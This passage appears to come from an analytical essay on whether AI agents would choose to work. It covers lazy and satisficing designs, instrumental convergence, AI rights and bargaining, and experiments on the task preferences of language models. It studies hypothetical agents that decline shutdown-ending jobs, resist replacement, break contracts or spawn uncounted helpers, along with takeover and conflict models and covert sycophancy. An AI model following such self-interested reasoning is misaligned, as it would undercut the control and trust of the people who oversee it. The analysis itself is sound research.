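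| 1 | 50 | 48 | 40 | −10 |
| 2 | 75 | 71 | 55 | −45 |
| 3 | 87 | 81 | 57 | −93 |
| 4 | 93 | 85 | 53 | −147 |
| 5 | 96 | 86 | 46 | −204 |

The agent stops when another hour would add less than *c* to the value of the accounts. If *c* is 10, it works for three hours, because the fourth would add only 6. If *c* is 2, it works for all five hours, and if *c* is 60, it never starts.

The same agent can work much harder when more is at stake. If the accounts were ten times as valuable, even the fifth hour would add 30, so the agent with a cost of 10 an hour would work all five hours. Greater ability has a similar effect. If that agent became ten times as fast, it could do an hour's worth of the original work in six minutes, at a cost of 1, so it would do all five hours' worth in half an hour.

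Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that lazy machines would be safe. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe asking people who claim to have no great ambitions what they would do with a friendly genie that reliably granted their wishes and warned them of every side effect, and whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria. A person unwilling to put effort into a large project might still do it if it took only a wish.

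### Cheap helpers and "good enough"

A lazy agent can also get someone else to do the work. Suppose the agent with a cost of 10 can set up a helper in half an hour, and the helper then spends five hours on the accounts. The accounts are worth 96, minus 5 for the agent's own effort, which leaves 91. Doing the work itself would give the agent at most 57, so it sets up the helper. Its laziness has increased the total work from three hours to five and a half.

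Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a very lazy person who sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant to do all their work from then on. A machine in that position could have a large effect on the world while making hardly any effort itself.

The designer could make the agent count the helper's effort too. Five hours from the helper would then give a score of 96 − 10 × 5.5 = 41, and no shorter job for the helper would beat 57, so the agent would do three hours of work itself. But the designer would then have to define what counts as a helper. A copy of the agent should count, and perhaps a spreadsheet that recalculates overnight. It's less clear whether to count a colleague who reads the agent's report and spends a month reorganising the department. Counting all effort would be worse, because the agent could then improve its score by stopping other people from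 working.

Some designs don't penalize effort, but instead make the agent accept any result that is good enough, which is usually called satisficing. Suppose the agent will accept any set of accounts scoring at least 85. It could produce one by working for three hours, running a helper all night, or taking over every computer in the office. A satisficer has no reason to choose the modest plan, so its choice depends on something else, such as which plan it considers first. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that satisficing is not stable, because an agent that doesn't want to exert much effort can still build one that does.

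A satisficer that tries to be as sure as possible of reaching its target could do even more. Three hours' work might give it a 97% chance, a helper that rechecks everything might raise that to 99%, and a second helper might raise it a little further. The designer would also have to let it accept a set probability of success as good enough. Telling it to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort would bring back the earlier problem, because setting up a helper takes half an hour and doing the accounts takes three hours.

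### Whether developers could make laziness last

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could build a reliably lazy superintelligence even if they wanted to. They accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy person. They imagine a large international project that penalises a model in training for doing more than a problem requires, or for persisting with one that would take too much effort. They predict this would produce only "something like a surface patch", which would fail as developers pushed the system to do things like cure cancer and as it began to modify itself.

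Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler basis for planning than pushing it only gently and without building anything that pushes harder. They also suggest that an agent with several preferences remains unsatisfied if any one of them is unsatisfied. An agent might be content with adequate accounts, office space and electricity, but if it also wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would still have a reason to keep going.

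The point about helpers holds for agents that count only their own effort. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing itself of its laziness if there were an easy enough way. That is true of a satisficer, but not of every agent that follows the formula. Suppose the agent with a cost of 10 could reduce that cost to zero in six minutes. It would then work for at least five hours. By its present standard, five hours would give 96 − 50 − 1 = 45, which is less than the 57 it gets by staying lazy, so it should refuse the cure. It would accept only if it didn't mind how hard its future self worked.

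The claim that training would produce only a surface patch is a prediction, and the appeal to simplicity isn't enough to establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares present simplicity as a lesson that seems to recur in research on the problem, but what is simple to describe may not be what training finds. A one-line formula can describe a lazy agent, but a language model has no place where developers could write that formula. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would reliably produce such an agent, though they don't claim that it never could.

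A defender of limited-effort designs could argue that evolution gave people an aversion to effort that affects much of what they do, so selection can evidently produce more than a superficial aversion. Developers might imitate this by subtracting a little reward for every step a model takes, but that would also reward the model for skimping on work the grader didn't check. The human example also supports critics of these designs, because people who dislike effort invented the washing machine and hire accountants, so the work still gets done.

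Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that companies won't build lazy AI, because users won't want it to be lazy about their requests. This seems right about the requested work, since few clients would pay for half-finished accounts. It is less convincing about work the client didn't request. Clients pay for computing time, so they have a reason to prefer a system that stops when the accounts are done. After the July incident, OpenAI also thought it worth testing whether its models went beyond their intended scope. A company could therefore make money from a system that does the task diligently and nothing extra, though such a system wouldn't be lazy.

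A defender could also put the limit outside the agent. The step limit in Benchek and colleagues' software applied whatever the model was inclined to do, so it didn't depend on training the model to be lazy. A superintelligence might start a helper that the software didn't count, but a bookkeeping system with no means of starting other programs couldn't. For that system, even a habit that Yudkowsky and Soares would call a surface patch might be enough.

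## Working as a means to other goals

Many accountants keep books only because they are paid to. A machine could also do accounting it doesn't care about in order to get something it does care about. Bostrom's sand counter, for example, would have a reason to balance books only if this helped it count sand, as it would if somebody gave it computing time in return. The designed servants that Bales and Petersen discuss don't need a further reason to work, because they want to serve for its own sake.

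### Goals that very different agents may share

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, is a robot that wants only to play chess. It has a reason to stay on, because it can't play if somebody switches it off, and a reason to improve itself, because better algorithms would improve every later game. More energy and computing hardware would also help, as would making sure that nobody replaced its goal. The robot needn't value its life, intelligence or possessions for their own sake.

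Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

He allows that an agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less once it stops moving. He also allows that if an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already hold all the resources. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

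Work isn't on Bostrom's list, but it can be a way to get things that are. A later post on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists trade as one way for a system to get resources that others hold, alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A system that has nothing to sell except its labour can trade only by working.

### Why the same goal can favour working or stopping

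An AI that wants to count sand but has no computer of its own has a reason to do the books for a firm that will lend it one in return. Bookkeeping also uses computing time that could go to counting sand, so if the AI later gets enough computers of its own, the same goal gives it a reason to stop.

The sand counter would also have a reason to do its job if the firm ran only the systems that did their jobs, because it has to keep running to count sand. But suppose the firm asks it to move all the records to a new product and plans to switch it off afterwards. Finishing would then end its counting, so it would have a reason to decline unless it believed that the firm would leave a copy running to count sand.

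An AI might work to earn trust. If it keeps careful accounts for a firm this month, the firm may lend it a larger computer next month. Bostrom points out that an agent might even make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it, and Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that does this. But an agent that keeps its word only because trust is useful has no reason to keep it once it no longer needs anyone's trust.

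Bostrom thinks instrumental goals are a poor guarantee of safe behaviour. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as it expected cooperation to produce the most digits. If its situation changed and it expected to get more digits by harming people, its behaviour would change at once. An employer could see years of excellent work and have no warning of this, because the machine's skill and goal would not have changed.

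### A rule for when to work

An agent that works only as a means to something else can follow a simple rule. It should work while

expected value of working ≥ expected value of its best alternative,

with both sides measured by the agent's own goal. The accounts themselves count for nothing in this calculation.

Suppose the sand counter keeps the books for an accounting firm. At first it depends on the firm, which owns the only computer it can use and lets it count sand overnight. If it does the accounts, there is a 95% chance that the firm keeps it running and it counts 100 million grains a month, so its expected count is 0.95 × 100 = 95 million. If it declines, there is a 20% chance that the firm leaves it running anyway. With no accounts to do, it could then count 300 million grains a month. The expected count from declining is therefore 0.2 × 300 = 60 million, which is lower, so it does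 the accounts.

A university that studies beaches then offers the sand counter enough computing time to count 150 million grains a month. Working for the firm is still worth only 95, so the sand counter would leave. The firm then offers it a share of its fees, which would pay for counting another 80 million grains. Working is now worth 0.95 × 180 = 171, so the sand counter stays. Any share that paid for at least 58 million extra grains would have been enough.

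After a few years the sand counter has saved enough of its share to buy its own computers, which can count 400 million grains a month. The firm has since sold its old computer and wants the accounts done on the new ones, which would take up half their time. If the sand counter agrees, it will count 200 million grains a month and its share will pay for another 80 million, for a total of 280 million, compared with 400 million if it stops working.

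| Situation | Value of working | Value of best alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the firm | 95 | 60 | Work |
| Offered a share of the proceeds | 171 | 150 | Work |
| Able to count without the firm | 280 | 400 | Stop |

The sand counter is equally good at bookkeeping in all three situations. An accountant who has saved enough to retire early makes much the same calculation. The firm could still keep the sand counter by raising the sand counter's share to 200 million grains, but only if the bookkeeping is worth that much to the firm.

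The firm could also have responded to the university's offer by offering the sand counter a chance of promotion. A 30% chance of a computer that could count an extra 200 million grains next month would add 60 million expected grains to the original 95 million. The total of 155 million would exceed the 150 million expected from the alternative. This works only if the sand counter believes the firm, because it decides based on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it had thought at the start that the firm was 50% likely to leave it running after a refusal, it would have expected 150 million grains from declining and refused to do the accounts.

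Payment also has to be something the agent can use to pursue its goal. A cash bonus would be worthless to a sand counter that couldn't spend it. Current language models have no such simple goal, so it's unclear what would count as payment to them. A later section covers experiments that offered them rewards.

### Why a useful goal may not be worth pursuing

The decision rule also helps explain a common criticism of instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that things like resources and technology would be useful to agents with many different goals. The second is that it would be rational for such agents to pursue them, which doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would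 take, and he might fail anyway.

So the sand counter may not take a job even though wages would help it. It has to consider what the job would require, how likely the firm is to pay, and what else it could do. Gallow warns that saying an AI "will be incentivised" to get something can mean either that having it would be useful or that pursuing it would be rational. People often give evidence that something would be useful and then draw conclusions about behaviour.

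Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could get resources with so few drawbacks that doing so would nearly always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the machine's desires. This seems right about drawbacks in general, though some, such as the time a task takes, tend to shrink as ability rises.

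Gallow also tests the claim about pursuit mathematically. He imagines an agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely than chance to choose some options over others. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. Even so, he finds that the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires, and options that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to choose survival, self-improvement or resources.

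A job could keep more choices open by paying a wage, or close them off by taking up all the agent's time, so these tendencies are weak evidence about whether it would work. An AI system's desires are also not chosen at random. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary thing. Knowing how developers trained an AI accountant would probably help more than Bostrom's list in predicting whether it would want to work.

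Other critics focus on how far an agent would go to gain money or power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he very much hopes to be paid each month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to control the world, and a machine could likewise want a wage without wanting control. Thorstad argues that warnings of an AI takeover assume that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which the usual arguments don't establish.

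His evidence from language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is only a stated preference because the answer had no consequences.

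*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a conclusion between Bostrom's and his critics'. It finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but notes that without knowing what an agent wants, it's often impossible to say which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. The sand counter that depends on an accounting firm is far from being such an agent.

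### A job that a capable system might decline

Self-improvement is on both Omohundro's list and Bostrom's, because a more capable system will usually do better at whatever it wants. The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many systems would nevertheless have good reason to avoid it. He starts from the standard argument that people should fear AI systems that are more capable than they are and have different goals, and says it also applies to an AI system considering whether to build a better one.

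Suppose a developer asks a paperclip-making system to build a more capable successor. The system could copy the reward it was trained on, but this might not give the successor the right goal. If that reward teaches each system to value only the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel.

The system may also have come to value something other than what its developers rewarded. For example, it might value bending metal because that was how it made paperclips. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips from molten metal is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but a system that cared only about bending metal would consider it a failure. To prevent this, the system would have to find its own goal among billions of weights and give its successor the same goal, which human researchers don't know how to do.

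Something like this has happened in a much simpler system. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests in a virtual world, where each chest needed a key and there were more chests than keys. It was rewarded only for opening chests. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

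Some improvements put a system's goals at more risk than others. Salib thinks moving to faster hardware would be fairly safe, though even this might change the goals. He thinks a system might gladly accept being replaced if it could make sure its successor shared its highest priorities.

Whether a system would decline therefore depends on the order in which it learns to understand the risk, improve AI, and give a successor the goals it intends. Salib expects it to understand the risk first. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has worked out how to guarantee an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI systems become roughly as capable as people, "at least if the AIs have any say".

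Under the decision rule, such a system might still accept the job. Suppose it expects to bend 100 million paperclips if it carries on alone. A successor that shared its goal would bend 1,000 million, and one that didn't would bend none. The system should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is at least 10%. If the developer would otherwise have someone else build one, leaving the original system able to bend only 20 million, a 2% chance would be enough. Salib's argument is strongest when the risk of a different goal is high and refusing would prevent the successor from being built.

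*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a system that retrained itself and ended up with a different goal might not have made a mistake. The argument matters less when the successor is a separate system, because the original would still want to bend metal and would have less of it to bend.

AI developers now report that their models do much of the work of AI research, including work on the next generation of models. These reports don't refute Salib's prediction, which is about systems that have goals of their own, understand that a successor might not share them, and can decline to help build it. He expected that people might push AI forward themselves, and in a footnote he sets aside tool-like systems that researchers could use for this but that have no picture of their own goals. A model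 whose only lasting aim is to do what its user asks also loses nothing by helping to build a successor with different aims.

The reports suggest that understanding the argument isn't enough to make a model refuse. Salib found that even GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Today's models may have no goals that a successor would threaten, or they may have such goals but no real option to decline. The reports don't show which is true, which makes Salib's prediction hard to test. Researchers would have to let a model choose between this research and other work, without penalizing it for choosing the other work.

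### Paying a machine to work

If a system's goals differ from its employer's, the employer may still be able to compensate it for working. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, describes corporations that would have AI agents working for them. Even agents with quite different goals could be useful to such a corporation if it limited what they could do and let them use a small share of its resources for their own purposes. The corporation wouldn't pay them money, because they would have no legal identity with which to hold it. The sand counter's overnight computing time is compensation of this kind, and the sand counter would have no legal remedy if the firm took that time away.

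In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. Their main aim is to protect people. They argue that without these rights, the best strategy for both people and AI systems would be to destroy or permanently disempower the other side, even though the conflict would be damaging. With these rights, the two sides could make many small deals that benefit both, and each would have a reason to keep the peace to keep the deals going.

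An example shows why repetition matters. A client pays the sand counter in advance for a month's accounts. If it keeps the fee and does nothing, it gains 10 units and loses the client. If it does the work, it gains only 2 units after costs, but there is a 95% chance of another contract each month. The expected total from working is

2 + 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 40,

so it should do the work. If the chance of another contract were only 75%, the total would be 8, and it should keep the fee. A court could change this by ordering it to pay 5 units in damages, which would reduce the gain from breaking the contract to 5. But a system that owns nothing can't pay damages, so its right to hold property protects the client too.

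Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would prevent every conflict. It's also uncertain whether companies would want to build systems with them, a question raised in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The accounting firm offered a share of its fees only after the university made a better offer. A company whose system couldn't work for anyone else would have little reason to pay it, so the law might have to require the company to grant the rights.

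Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines when bargaining would fail, using a model that political scientists developed to explain wars. Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 100. In a conflict, the AI side has a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. Conflict is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to the AI side and 60 − 10 = 50 to people. Any deal that gives the AI side between 30 and 50 is better for both sides than conflict.

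The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI side thinks its chance of winning is 70%, it will hold out for at least 60. If people think the AI side's chance is 40%, they will insist on keeping at least 50, and there isn't enough to satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

A deal can also fail because the balance of power is changing. If everyone expects the AI side's chance of winning a conflict to rise from 40% to 80%, they know the AI side will later be able to demand at least 70. That would leave people with at most 30. Conflict now is worth 50 to them, so they may prefer it unless the AI side can commit to the original terms. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow, as well as measuring them better.

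These problems could arise in a labour dispute well short of war, and Goldstein suggests that AI systems might first act together by striking at the companies that employ them. His model assumes that the two sides have roughly comparable power. He says it does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, as people are compared with ants, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job

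Trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. Optimists about trade with superintelligent machines often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

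| Country | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater for buns. If it makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hotdogs, it spends 8 hours on the buns and saves the 9 hours the hotdogs would have taken. Sylvania spends 15 hours on the extra hotdogs and saves 20 hours on buns.

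Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but points out that it assumes both countries' workers will go on existing. Freedonia gains only one hour from the trade. If it could save five hours by taking Sylvania's land, and taking it required less than four hours of work, trade would no longer be its best option. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to feed them enough to keep them alive.

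A person could be in the same position. If a machine can check a set of accounts for 50p of computing time, nobody has much reason to pay an accountant more than that. Comparative advantage implies that she could sell her work at some price, but not that she could live on the income.

Wealth does not make a machine generous. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that captured the rest would give up very little by sparing Earth's share. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault would give up the same fraction of his $170 billion by sending somebody about $77, but he won't do that just because he can afford to. Someone could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he wanted one and couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that a superintelligence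 would keep people around only if they were the best way to get something it wanted, which they almost never would be.

Salib and Goldstein recognise the problem. In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether very capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. It also mentioned cost disease, in which services whose productivity rises slowly become more expensive relative to goods whose productivity rises quickly. People might earn a good living from such services if buyers still insisted on a human provider, but an AI whose goal was to count sand wouldn't insist on one.

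Legal rights could still make trade safer by penalizing anyone who takes what belongs to someone else. If a court or an army would make Freedonia lose ten hours' labour for seizing the land, Freedonia does better by continuing to trade buns for hotdogs. But this depends on enforcement that the stronger side can't ignore, so the proposal looks more promising for AI systems about as powerful as people than for a superintelligence.

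A machine's job is no more secure. Suppose the sand counter costs the firm £3 an hour to run, including its share of the fees, and a newer system can do the same accounts for £2. Unless the sand counter accepts a smaller share, the firm has no commercial reason to keep it.

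## Which tasks language models choose

The sand counter's decisions are easy to work out because it has a single goal. Language models have no such goal, so researchers can only learn which work they would choose by offering them a choice. The bookkeeping tests didn't offer one.

### Why the model has to do what it picks

It's easier to ask a model what it likes than to test what it chooses, but people's answers to such questions don't reliably predict what they do. Someone may say she would happily do a charity's accounts, then never make time for it. Her answer was a stated preference, which committed her to nothing. If she had to spend the next Saturday on whatever she picked, her choice would be a revealed preference.

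Post-training teaches language models how to talk about themselves, so a model that claims to enjoy all work equally may just be repeating what it learned there. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the way they act. It also criticises an experiment that claimed to measure revealed preferences by telling models that they controlled a runaway trolley. The question was still hypothetical, since the models had no action to carry out.

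In their experiments, Wang and colleagues show a model two tasks and tell it to write A or B on the first line, then do the task it picked. Economists use a similar method when they ask people to choose between two lotteries and then play the one they chose, so anyone who misreports their preference gets the lottery they like less.

The comparison with people assumes that it matters to the model which task it does, and the experiment is partly meant to test this. A model with no disposition should choose at random or always take the first option. If it picks the same kinds of task across hundreds of pairs, regardless of which option comes first, it has a preference in the behavioural sense.

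### Short lists and long ones

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from 10 developers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of their three experiments, the models chose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The other tedious tasks were sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 choices.

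A model that simply favored less work would choose the shorter version of every task. To measure aversion to tedium separately, the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed about the same number of tokens. Suppose that when the shorter version takes about 300 tokens, a model chooses it 80% of the time for sorting but 50% of the time for crossword clues. Its tedium aversion at that length is the difference, 30 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over a range of lengths.

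Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and grouped the models by whether they reason, or write out intermediate thoughts, before answering.

| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and tedium aversion | Probability of a correlation this strong by chance |
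|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 9 | 0.83 | 1% |
| Never reason | 9 | 0.58 | 10% |

The remaining two models adjust how much they reason, and two are too few for a correlation. The result for models that never reason is weak. The correlation falls to 0.28 if only the models' rank order counts, so it may depend on a few extreme cases. The correlations with six other measures of capability ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for models that always reason and from 0.32 to 0.78 for those that never do.

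Among models that never reason, the more capable ones differed from the weaker ones mainly in choosing shorter tedious tasks. Among models that always reason, the more capable ones also chose longer creative tasks. These choices resemble boredom more than laziness, though they don't show whether a model feels anything. An agent that was lazy in the sense defined earlier would mind its own effort, so it would cut down on creative tasks like crossword clues too.

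This might lend some support to the commenter who predicted in 2013 that a superintelligence would find human jobs too dull. However, the more capable models are also mostly newer, and their developers trained them differently. Among the models that always reason, tedium aversion correlated with release date at 0.66. Wang and colleagues don't claim that capability causes the aversion.

A simpler explanation might be that the tedious tasks have right answers. A model converting 160 temperatures without showing its work has 160 chances to make a mistake, while no crossword clue it writes would be exactly wrong. If training has taught a model to avoid errors, it might choose the shorter list to avoid making them. Researchers could test this by offering tedious tasks that models almost never get wrong, such as copying out a list.

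### Questions and jobs

In another experiment, each model chose one of two questions and answered it. Wang and colleagues selected 180 real questions from Quora, 20 from each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They also made 20 "leisure" questions by letting models write about anything they wanted, then having a language model invent a question that might have prompted each piece. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a chatty question about what makes fungi so special.

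Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Requests to explain a concept came next, followed by troubleshooting. All 20 models avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. A model's most and least preferred categories were typically more than 600 points apart, which means it would choose the favourite over the least preferred about 97% of the time.

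The researchers used a larger set of 514 questions to test what else affected the choices. Obscene wording lowered a question's rating by 463 points. Models preferred well-written questions, questions from people who seemed distressed, and questions where an answer could help a lot. They avoided questions when the person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer. This lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". For example, a model that no longer tells a novelist her dull book is wonderful may still prefer to answer someone else's question.

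The last of the three experiments used professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection for testing models on economically valuable work. A model chose between tasks from two industries and began work on one. The software cut it off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model couldn't have known this when it chose. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also below average. Accounting firms belong to the top group in official US statistics, but the group's average doesn't show how models ranked accounting.

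The models agreed less about industries than about categories of question. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for categories.

### More capable models choose more consistently

If a model prefers ledgers to poems, poems to crosswords and crosswords to ledgers, its preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because ledgers would need a higher utility than themselves. Such a model is also easy to exploit, since it might pay a little each time to swap its task for one it prefers and end up with the task it started with.

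Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 for the questions) and stronger preferences between the options (0.51). Mazeika and colleagues had reported the same two trends in *Utility Engineering* (2025), but from stated preferences about outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The pattern therefore also appears when models have to do what they choose. However, a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, which also measured revealed preferences, found that they were only moderately coherent.

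Some of the cycles come from the order of the options. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by 964 Elo points, which means odds of about 257 to 1 if it had no other preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points. Models that reason had much smaller order biases on average.

The researchers estimated each model's bias and removed it from the Elo scores, which is reasonable when the bias is modest. But when a model nearly always takes the first option, the few exceptions provide little evidence about which tasks it likes.

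They counted cycles in the raw choices, without this correction. When they left out the most biased models, the link between capability and consistency weakened somewhat for the questions (−0.60) and nearly disappeared for the professional tasks (−0.25). They prefer the result for all 20 models, because a model that follows the order of the options is incoherent whatever the reason. That is a fair description of behaviour, but a model that always takes the first option is closer to the indifferent agent described earlier than to an agent with conflicting tastes.

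More capable models seem to care more, in the behavioural sense, about which task they get. A utility function describes their choices better than weaker models' choices, but this doesn't mean they pursue a goal the way the sand counter does.

### Whether the preferences are emergent

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want to sell models that take over tedious work, and they often reward models in training for doing it. Many of the models were also trained intensively in coding, yet they prefer reflecting on abstract topics to fixing a computer problem. The models also dislike real estate, though nobody seems to have had a motive to train that preference.

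These are good reasons to think that nobody intended the preferences, but training has many unintended effects. The researchers suggest that covert sycophancy, for example, comes from training on human ratings, which rewarded models for pleasing people. A preference can also come from the text a model first learned to predict. People complain about tedious work far more often than about writing metaphors, and through what Drexler calls the "mimicry channel", a model would pick up this pattern without being rewarded for it.

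To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to run the same tests on models before post-training. Wang and colleagues list the lack of this comparison as a limitation. Models at that stage may not follow an instruction to choose, but researchers could give them sentences to complete, as Lu and colleagues did to study the assistant persona.

The design of the experiment also partly explains the leisure result. The questions came from what models wrote when they could write anything, so it isn't surprising that models chose to answer them. The result shows that a model's free writing and its forced choices agree, but not that models want a break from work, since the fungi question is a request for an explanation, which was already the models' favourite kind of real question.

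The free writing varied little. Another model labelled 336 of 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. Wang and colleagues cite researchers who argue that training on human feedback penalises diversity and rewards answers that most people find acceptable. If they are right, post-training may have produced some of this shared tendency to write contemplative essays, although no developer set out to reward it.

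The researchers' use of output length to measure effort causes a different problem. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the number of tokens is a sensible measure of computation. But the researchers acknowledge that effort may involve more than computation, just as an hour of matching receipts can tire an accountant more than an hour of tax planning. If sorting took the model more effort per token than working on metaphors, the results could reflect an aversion to effort after all.

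### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic also tests which tasks its Claude models prefer and publishes results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five features of tasks: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency (roughly, how much a task leaves to the model's initiative).

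*Task Preferences*, a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. In every model tested, the best predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more than any other model's did. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved more agency. An employer might welcome this in a model that has to replace the accounting software, but less so in one that does routine work such as posting invoices.

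Preferences also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's summary of its tests reports that the later Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did. It was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to choose being more helpful to a user over its own circumstances. Anthropic's *Announcements* list two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, so finding out what the newest models prefer would require new tests.

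Anthropic trains the models it tests here, designs the tests, decides what to publish, and sells the models to people who would rather hear that the models like being helpful. Wang and colleagues provide a partial check. They tested four Claude models alongside those of other developers and also found that models preferred tasks that were helpful and unlikely to do harm.

The models' statements about themselves are harder to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them. He writes that nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what happened and that the company is investigating. His complaint concerns self-reports, but developers could train a model's choices between tasks in the same way, even by accident.

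Like the pairs of tasks that Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma, the correlations from Mythos Preview only compare tasks with one another. They don't show how often the model would decline both tasks.

### Putting a price on a favourite topic

Evidence of a preference is stronger if an agent will give something up for it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted a test from animal research that measures how much an animal will put up with to reach something it likes. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model move around a virtual building with four rooms.

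Each of the four rooms held 20 letters for the model to answer. One had letters on the topics the model had named, such as consciousness. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that dismissed the model as hollow or fake. The model toured all four rooms before it chose.

In some sessions, the model could move freely. In others, after four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In a third kind, the model earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism. The table gives the average number of letters each model read in these two rooms, over ten sessions of each kind.

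| Model | Free movement: favourite / criticism | Entry costs coins: favourite / criticism | Entry earns coins: favourite / criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
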